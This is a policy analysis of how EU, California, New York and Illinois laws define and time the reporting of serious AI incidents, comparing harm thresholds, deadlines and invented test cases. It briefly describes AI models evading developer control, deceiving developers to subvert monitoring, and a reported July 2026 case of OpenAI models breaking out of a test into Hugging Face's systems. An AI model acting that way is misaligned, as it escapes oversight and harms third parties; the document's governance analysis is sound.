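# Thresholds and timing in the definition of serious AI incidents

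## What a duty to report incidents consists of

Governments have long required companies in dangerous industries to report what goes wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine such industries in the United States, where hospitals must notify state agencies of severe incidents and airlines must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of certain accidents and collisions. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have now imposed a similar reporting duty for artificial intelligence. This is a legal obligation to tell an authority about certain events within a set time, and each law has to define those events. Most of the definitions depend on harm that has already happened, and some specify a number of casualties or a sum of money. This makes the test fairly clear, but it may also mean that the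 authority learns of a danger too late to do much about it, a problem long familiar to people who try to recognise famines, epidemics and wars in time.

### The parts of the duty

A complete reporting duty has five parts: someone who must report, an authority that receives the report, a trigger (the condition that makes an event reportable), a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has all five. A company that holds personal data must tell a named supervisory authority about a breach within 72 hours or risk a fine.

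Duties to report AI incidents often lack a deadline or a consequence for not reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. The paper identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Six set a period in hours or days, nineteen state no consequence, and only three have both a stated period and a consequence. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies, for example, ask for an immediate report when an AI incident threatens the wider financial system, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty.

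Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report is unenforceable if any of its parts is missing. That may be slightly too strong when the missing part is the reporting period, since a court could still find that a company waited unreasonably long, but an official would have no deadline to cite when demanding a report by a particular day. A missing consequence can also be deliberate. India's AI governance guidelines provide for a national incident database without the threat of penalties, and an advisory committee on AI in Indian finance recommended similar leniency to encourage timely disclosure.

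The choice of who must report limits what the authority can learn. In EU law the duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A provider can read its own model's logs, but the harm may show up in a hospital or bank it has never dealt with. The people harmed seldom go to officials either. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 percent of the time and to a government agency 10 percent of the time. To collect knowledge scattered across different groups of staff, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups ranging from pilots to airport employees.

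### What the reports are for

India's leniency makes much more sense if reports are meant to teach people something than if they are meant to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both aims, because the aims call for opposite designs. The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which aviation staff report hazards and mistakes. NASA, which has no regulatory power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Accountability systems instead rely on companies fearing the authority. According to one estimate, US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10 percent, possibly because firms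 became more careful.

Reports can also set off an emergency response and supply data for statistics, which makes four purposes in all. An invented case shows how much they differ. A water company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in other software on its own, set the chlorine dose at its treatment plants. One night at the Hillside plant, the agent misreads a sensor and raises the dose to a dangerous level. An operator happens to smell the chlorine and closes the outlet before any water leaves. Three weeks later the agent makes the same error at the Riverside plant, nobody notices, and forty people fall ill.

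A health authority that wants to warn households needs a trigger that applies as soon as unsafe water can reach the pipes at Riverside, even if the evidence is thin and nobody is ill yet. Engineers at other water companies, who want to avoid the fault, need the report from Hillside, where nobody came to harm. With that report, they might have prevented the Riverside incident. A regulator considering a fine needs harm it can prove and a company it can hold responsible, so forty patients would be a suitable trigger. A statistician needs reports of every dosing error, including trivial ones, under a rule that stays the same from year to year.

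The regulator's trigger is a harm threshold, which an event meets only when harm of a stated kind or size has happened. It is a casualty threshold if the law sets that size as a number of people killed or injured. The health authority and the engineers need an early trigger, which an event can meet before it has harmed anyone. No single trigger suits all four readers, and the field has not agreed on which of them to serve. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports as an open question.

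People want different things from the same incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, want the reports to help policymakers learn from harm in other countries and identify high-risk systems. They propose 29 items of information for each report, seven of them mandatory. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues on statistical grounds for extending the EU duty to incidents of every type, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest, because a model that tracks phases in the growth of incidents needs near-real-time data. Existing reports are a poor basis for such work because, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, they go to different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

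### Five moments between an event and a response

Even a well-chosen trigger protects no one until people act on it. An incident passes through five stages: the event happens (occurrence), someone notices it (detection), someone decides that it meets the legal definition (classification), the company tells the authority (report), and the authority or the company responds (action). Delays can occur between any two consecutive stages.

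Suppose that the overdose at Riverside begins on the 1st of the month. On the 3rd, calls from doctors lead the company to test its water. Its lawyers conclude on the 7th that the illnesses meet the legal definition, and the company files its report on the 11th. On the 18th the authority orders every treatment works to switch the agent off. The 17 days consist of two days of detection delay, four of classification delay, four to prepare the report and seven before the authority acted. A law that required a report within one day of classification would have shortened the total by three days. Laws start the reporting period at different points, and the starting point determines which delays a deadline can shorten.

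Detection is harder for AI than the example suggests, because much of the harm happens out of the developer's sight. Sidhu and colleagues describe three ways providers try to detect problems. Automatic filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine the flagged exchanges, and periodic log reviews look for what both have missed. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in a service that its operator was monitoring. When the effects are spread thinly among the public, providers may see nothing and depend on the people affected to report them. The delay before detection is also hard to measure, because the European Commission's report template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them.

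Classification gives a company more room to hesitate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trigger depends on its underlying definitions and data, so gaps in them carry through to reporting. A vague definition also rewards companies that are reluctant to report. When the US road safety regulator left unclear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim conclude from such cases that vagueness damages both learning and accountability.

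The last gap, between report and action, gets the least attention in discussions of deadlines. In December 2025, The Future Society brought together 36 experts from twelve countries for a closed session on serious incidents, as part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, its summary of the session, argues that earlier detection has value only if someone can then intervene. Government AI safety institutes have the technical staff to understand a report but no enforcement power, while many regulators have that power but lack the staff. A checklist for comparing countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* therefore asks for official records showing that authorities have received or handled specific incidents, as well as for a reporting channel and a legal duty.

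### The OECD's five terms

The most widely used vocabulary for classifying incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out five definitions after a review of more than thirty standards, laws and other frameworks. The definitions are not binding, and the OECD meant them as a common reference that each country could adapt.

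An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people or damages their health; disrupts critical infrastructure; violates human rights or legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harms property, communities or the environment. It is a *serious AI incident* if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health, if the disruption of infrastructure is both serious and irreversible, or if the violation of rights or the harm to property, communities or the environment is serious. An *AI disaster* is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

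The two remaining terms cover harm that has not happened. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster. Severity and the difference between actual and potential harm therefore place every event:

| How severe | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
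| Harm of any of the four kinds | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Death, or serious harm of the four kinds | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| A community or society may be unable to cope alone | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard (no separate term) |

Riverside is an AI incident, and a serious one if any of the forty suffered serious harm. Hillside is a serious AI hazard because the water could have killed someone. Specifically, it is a near miss, an event that almost caused harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by luck. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but a hazard can exist without any event. For example, an agent that will misread a certain sensor is already a hazard on the day the company installs it.

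Other writers define incidents differently. Wei and Heim count a near miss as a kind of incident and use "hazard" for a flaw in the system itself, so Hillside is an incident under their definition but not under the OECD's. Anyone comparing counts of "AI incidents" from two sources has to check which definition each uses.

The OECD's scheme leaves two matters to judgement, because Perset and Aranda let each country decide what "serious" means and give no figure for how likely a harm must be before it "could plausibly" follow. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes risk as a function of probability and severity, yet the definitions grade only severity. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents shows the practical effect. It searches the news and uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents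 and Hazards Monitor*, an event takes the label given to most of its news articles, so an event first marked as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled as hazards. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

### Damage or concern

The experts at the Athens Roundtable described the same divide as a choice between damage-centred and concern-centred definitions. According to The Future Society's summary, a damage-centred definition covers only tangible, proven harm to health, property or fundamental rights, while a concern-centred definition also covers near misses and hazards. A duty to report only what the OECD calls incidents would be damage-centred, and extending it to what the OECD calls hazards would make it concern-centred.

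A definition is under-inclusive when it leaves out events that the authority needs to hear about. Some US state laws, for example, exempted encrypted data from the duty to report breaches, and companies then did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap saw about 13 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An over-inclusive definition produces so many reports that officials cannot find the important ones. In medicine, one hospital study found that 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. At that rate, an authority used to ten reports a year could expect up to three thousand more if it also asked for near misses.

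Whether a definition includes too much or too little depends on the purpose of the report. In the water example, a rule that required a report only after forty illnesses would suit the regulator but be useless to the engineers. The Athens participants also disagreed about whether incidents should include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with AI-made videos, and whether they should include diffuse effects with no single cause, such as widespread job losses from automation. Lowering the harm threshold would not settle either dispute, because both are about which kinds of events count.

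The Future Society reports support, though no consensus, for a compromise that combines a broad definition with compulsory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses and early warnings. Others want near misses to be compulsory to report as well. The compromise relies heavily on the voluntary channel, and evidence on such channels is mixed. American railways copied the aviation system, again with NASA as the neutral recipient, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect that AI developers may be as hard to persuade as the railways, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

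## How the laws in force draw the line

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all define serious AI incidents mainly by damage, but they measure it differently. EU law lists four kinds of harm and mostly requires the harm to be "serious", so a single patient in hospital can be enough. The three states share a definition built around a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As of December 2026, California's act and the EU duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models are in force. The New York and Illinois acts take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's wider duty, which covers AI used in fields such as hiring and border control, will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

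### Four kinds of harm in EU law

The EU AI Act's term for a reportable event is *serious incident*. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives them as:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
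- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell the authorities of the country where a serious incident happened. High-risk systems are those that EU lawmakers consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They include systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control.

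The four outcomes closely match the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except on rights. The OECD definition covers only serious violations of rights, while the Act's text covers any infringement.

The European Commission published draft guidance on how it interprets the definition on 26 September 2025. Its announcement, *AI Act* (2025), gives early detection of risks as the first aim of the reporting duty. That aim fits poorly with a definition that lists only harms, although the draft reads some terms broadly enough to prompt earlier reports.

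The first half of the definition, an incident or malfunction, excludes very little. The requirement that harm follows narrows the duty to report. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and most software has these problems sooner or later.

A provider must report a serious incident even if its AI system caused the harm only indirectly. Latham & Watkins describe one of the Commission's examples, in which an AI system analyses a patient's results wrongly and the patient comes to harm only after a clinician acts on the analysis. The Commission applies the same reasoning when a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. The provider does not need proof of a causal link, because a "reasonable likelihood" of one is sufficient under Article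 73.

**Health.** According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's definition of serious harm to health covers a life-threatening illness, a temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay, and medical treatment to prevent any of these. Admitting one of the forty patients at Riverside for a single night would make the event a serious incident. A patient can also count if doctors had to intervene to prevent a serious illness.

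**Infrastructure.** Under the draft, a disruption is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. It is "irreversible" if, for example, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure, cannot restore essential data such as patient records, or has lost specialised equipment that is hard to replace. This outcome comes closest to an early trigger because a threat can be imminent before anyone is hurt, but the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. If an AI system caused a three-day blackout that endangered people on home ventilators, and engineers restored the power without replacing anything, the disruption would be serious but reversible. The provider would have to report it only if it led to one of the other outcomes, such as an injury. The disruption at Riverside is also reversible, because the water company can flush the pipes and return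 to normal dosing. The provider would have to report Riverside because of the patients, and would not have to report Hillside at all.

For fundamental rights, the Commission's draft guidance sets the threshold well above the text of the Act. Taylor Wessing explains that an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and does so on a large scale. The aim is to prevent an excessive number of reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) includes recruitment and credit scoring among its examples. A hiring tool that rejects one applicant because of her sex would therefore not trigger a report, but one that does the same to thousands of women would. Someone still has to decide how many rejected applicants count as a large scale. The guidance also does not bind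 the courts, so a company that relies on the draft takes the risk that a judge could hold that any infringement counts, as the text of the Act implies.

According to Taylor Wessing, whether harm to property is serious depends on the financial loss, the property's cultural value and whether the damage is permanent. A provider can therefore treat the loss of a medieval altarpiece as more serious than the loss of a more expensive warehouse, which a fixed monetary threshold would not allow. The test for environmental harm comes from existing EU directives and is whether the damage to ecosystems is irreversible or long-lasting.

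Article 73 also sets its shortest deadline for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the term covers both actual and likely harm, so it could trigger reports before harm occurs. But the sentence that creates the duty mentions only serious incidents, so it is unclear whether a provider must report a widespread infringement that has not yet led to one of the four outcomes. A&O Shearman describes the draft guidance as covering reports of both serious incidents and widespread infringements.

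Many providers will report much less than the definition suggests. Some already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, such as those on financial services, critical infrastructure and medical devices, so under the AI Act they have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI system in a medical device misreads scans and patients die, the report goes to the authorities for medical devices. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it spreads reports about AI even more widely among regulators.

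DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure around them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the related problem that the procedure depends on someone first judging an incident to be serious, and nothing ensures that two providers would judge the same incident alike.

### A draft and a postponement

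Article 73 required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came out almost eight weeks late, and companies could comment until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* covers Commission guidance from May to July 2026 on the classification of high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency, but does not mention incidents. The readings of "serious", "irreversible" and "large scale" therefore remain provisional.

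The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and reports that it postpones the obligations on high-risk systems by fixed periods. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

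It is less clear whether the Omnibus also postponed Article 73. According to the timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the remaining parts of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone took effect on 2 August 2026. An online edition of the Act still gave that date for Article 73 in September. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules on those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most plausible reading is that the article is formally in force but does not yet bind anyone. If a hiring tool discriminates against thousands of people in the spring of 2027, its provider probably has no duty to report this under Article 73.

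Older systems may stay outside the duty for much longer. According to Mondaq, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service on the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a water company installed its dosing agent in 2026 and the design never changed significantly, the agent's provider might never have to report an overdose under the Act. Mondaq adds that the position of systems run by public authorities is uncertain.

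### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It covers models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to cause harm across society. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that under the Omnibus, the AI Office will also receive serious incident reports about AI systems that it supervises, such as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

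The duty in Article 55 concerns AI models, but the definition of "serious incident" it relies on refers to AI systems, and the draft guidance does not cover Article 55. Companies therefore have to rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the events that the Code covers. Most correspond to the four outcomes in the Act, and each event has its own deadline.

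The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration (unauthorised copying) of a model's weights, the numbers acquired in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Their theft injures nobody by itself, so the Code in effect adds an early trigger to a definition based on harm. But the Code has a weaker legal footing than the Act, and a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that theft alone is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

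In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

### California's critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, uses the term *critical safety incident*. It binds frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents involving such models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

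- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

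The first three require harm. If a developer finds that intruders have copied its best model, it has no duty to report the theft until somebody is hurt as a result, and it may not be able to tell whether a later injury is connected to the theft. Loss of control is also reportable only if it causes injury, but any bodily injury is enough, however slight. Damage to property does not count under this heading, so a model could escape its developer's control and destroy $900 million worth of data without the incident becoming reportable. The act does not define "loss of control".

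Deception is the only trigger in the act that can be met before any harm occurs, and it is narrow. The model has to deceive its own developer, so lying to a user, or to the staff of another company whose systems it has entered, does not count. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is also exempt, probably because developers would otherwise have a reason to run fewer such tests. The exemption does not cover evaluations with other purposes, so deception discovered by accident in a test of coding ability could be reportable. The behaviour must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which the act defines using the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

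*Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The act excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activities of the federal government, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

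The list of conduct is narrow. Suppose a frontier model miscalculates drug doses in a hospital and sixty patients die in one night. The number of deaths is high enough, but a miscalculation is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape. The event would probably not count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized, although lawyers would dispute whether the hospital had lost control of the model. Under EU law, a single death would satisfy the harm part of the definition.

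Even when the conduct qualifies, it is unclear how the figure of 50 applies to harm that has already happened. On a strict reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, while on a looser one it materialises when the dangerous event takes place, whatever the final toll. If a model attacked a hospital network in a way that could foreseeably have killed two hundred patients, and three died, the harm would be reportable only on the looser reading. The strict reading seems more natural, and a company reluctant to report would prefer it.

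### Where the figures came from

Two months before it passed, SB 53 had higher figures than the final law in one respect and broader wording in most others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 text, and the committee's September analysis covers the 5 September amendments, which produced the definitions that became law.

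| | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage in "catastrophic risk" | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Source of the harm | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Theft of weights | Always reportable | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
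| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside evaluations designed to elicit it | Same, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Every change in the table narrowed the definition except the lowering of the figure from 100 to 50, which widened it. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" may matter most in practice, since a fraud that a model repeats on thousands of victims is easier to describe as a scheme than as a single incident. The committee explained that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and listed among the changes the restriction of some incident categories to events that actually result in harm.

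No clear reason for choosing 50 has emerged. The California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen recent amendments without mentioning the new casualty figure. It also describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths, although the bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, a large difference because most disasters injure more people than they kill. Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations remained opposed unless the legislature amended it further, partly because they thought companies might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for a report.

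ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* criticised the law for requiring reports only in cases of physical harm. That is accurate for theft of weights and loss of control, but slightly too harsh overall, because deception and damage of over $1 billion can also be reportable.

### How the definition spread

New York's legislators originally took a different approach. Their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in 2025, used the term "safety incident", which meant either a known case of critical harm or an incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). According to ASIS International's *RAISE Act*, critical harm meant death or injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies would have had to disclose, for example, the theft of a dangerous model.

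This earlier text had a higher casualty figure than California's but covered many more events, because the figure described harm that might happen. The theft of a model was reportable if it was demonstrable evidence that mass harm had become more likely. A developer could still have disputed what counted as demonstrable, or how much the risk had to increase.

The trigger never took effect because an amending bill, S8828, replaced the whole article. The bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a general alignment with California, including lower fines and a delay in enforcement until January 2027. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word. The idea of increased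 risk remains only in the condition attached to deception. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing report only from a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

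Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the act as substantially modelled on the other two. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's four kinds of incident, the three kinds of conduct and both figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed law has the same exclusions. The main addition is that large developers must have an independent audit every year.

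Because California, New York and Illinois use uniform definitions, developers don't have to classify the same event under three different tests. But an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two, so no state can learn of it from another's mandatory reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the California law into practice, says the state still needs to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

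Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act of September 2026, which is a company's proposal and not a law in force, uses the same figures for a power to pause models. A high threshold is much easier to defend for pausing than for reporting. Pausing a model interrupts the work of everyone who depends on it, so a government needs a strong reason to do it, whereas a confidential report takes some of the developer's staff time. The figures have become a common measure of AI catastrophe, but the level of danger that justifies pausing a model need not be the level at which officials should first hear of a problem.

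### The definitions applied to four invented events

In the first event, a man with no training in chemistry gets expert-level help from a frontier model, makes a toxic gas and releases it in a railway station, seriously injuring 49 people. The second event is identical except that 51 people are injured. In the third, intruders copy a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers, and nobody knows of any harm. In the fourth, a model evades its developer's control, operates a warehouse robot and breaks one worker's wrist.

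| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU duty for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Gas attack, 49 seriously injured | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Gas attack, 51 seriously injured | Reportable | Probably reportable |
| Weights stolen, no known harm | Not reportable | Reportable under the Code of Practice |
| Loss of control, one broken wrist | Reportable | Reportable |

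EU law treats the two gas attacks alike because serious harm to one person is enough to meet the threshold. Some doubt remains about whether either attack qualifies, since a model that answered a question as it normally would has not malfunctioned, and people disagree about whether deliberate misuse is an incident. The Code of Practice settles whether the theft counts. The wrist injury counts if the AI Office follows the draft guidance for high-risk systems, which includes temporary impairments of the body.

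The state laws rank these events oddly. A broken wrist caused by loss of control of a model is reportable, but 49 gas victims probably are not, because the threshold of more than 50 casualties applies to catastrophic risk and not to loss of control. The threshold matters mainly when people misuse a model, or when a model acts without oversight but nobody has clearly lost control of it.

SB 53's numerical threshold is easier to apply than the word "serious", since 51 injuries are clearly more than 50. But the developer first has to establish that each injury is serious, that the model contributed materially, that the information was not already public and that everything arose from a single incident. SB 53 defines none of these terms, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could contest any of them. The EU definition also depends on judgement, but serious harm to one person is enough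 to meet it.

The strongest argument for the high figure is that it keeps the number of reports small, so that a state office with little experience of AI can read each one carefully. This argument holds for the gas attacks, which the police and newspapers would notice at once whatever the law required. But when weights are stolen, the developer may be the only one who knows. The state laws let it keep the theft secret until a thief uses the model to injure someone, and by then the copy may have been circulating for months.

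## When the reporting clock starts and how long it runs

Even when an event meets a legal definition, the authority may not hear of it for weeks. The delay depends partly on the reporting clock, which is the time a law allows for a report. Depending on the law, the clock starts when the event happens, when the company becomes aware of it, or when the company formally decides that it meets the definition.

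At Riverside these points fell on the 1st, 3rd and 7th of the month. With a 72-hour limit, the report would be due on the 4th, 6th or 10th, depending on which point the law used to start the clock.

The AI laws all start the clock at awareness, the decision, or some mixture of the two, rather than at the event, because a company cannot report what it does not know about. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI said it learned of its models' intrusion into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A short clock that started at the event could have run out before then. The laws also differ in how sure a company must be that its AI caused the harm.

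### Awareness in the EU rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it has established neither by then. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 15 days are a maximum, so a provider that confirms the link on day 3 but waits until day 15 to report is too late.

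The more serious the harm, the less evidence the provider needs before it must act. After a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. For infrastructure, the provider only has to be aware of a disruption for the two-day limit to start. EU rules on time limits require this period to include two working days, so a provider that learns of a disruption on a Friday has until Tuesday.

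The Act does not define "aware". Suppose an ambulance service tells the provider of its call-sorting software on 1 June that a caller came to serious harm after waiting too long for a crew. The provider doubts its software was at fault and investigates. If awareness means knowing about the harm, the report is due by 16 June, even if the investigation is unfinished. If it means knowing that the software contributed, the 15-day period has not yet begun. The wording favours the earlier date, since Article 73 treats the causal link as something a provider may establish after it learns of the incident. On the later reading, the 15 days would begin only when the provider already had to report immediately.

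The outer limit can also run, "where applicable", from when the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, becomes aware of the incident. Article 26 requires a deployer to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and to report it in the provider's place if it cannot reach the provider. "Where applicable" probably refers to cases where the deployer reports in the provider's place. On a broader reading, the provider's 15 days could expire before the ambulance service told it about the incident.

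Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the Digital Omnibus left these periods unchanged. They also apply to serious incidents during tests of high-risk systems in real conditions. In those tests, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test, so it cannot spend the reporting period deciding whether to act.

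For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware, even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect its model. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. A provider that has not signed has no fixed deadline, and the AI Office would have to argue about what counts as "undue" delay.

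### Discovery and reasonable belief in the US states

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the statute text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The law does not specify whether discovery means learning the facts or concluding that they meet the definition. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. If that is right, a developer could investigate for a month before the 15 days began.

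New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed the same arrangement, but legislators negotiated a stricter one. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The belief standard would be pointless if a developer could choose the later date, as one might argue it can, because a company normally knows the facts before it makes a determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by starting the clock only when the developer learns the facts.

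The belief standard makes it much harder to gain time by postponing a decision. An official can look at what the developer's engineers knew on a given day and ask whether a reasonable person would have believed an incident had occurred. But the belief must be about an incident that has already happened, so expecting one does not start the 72 hours.

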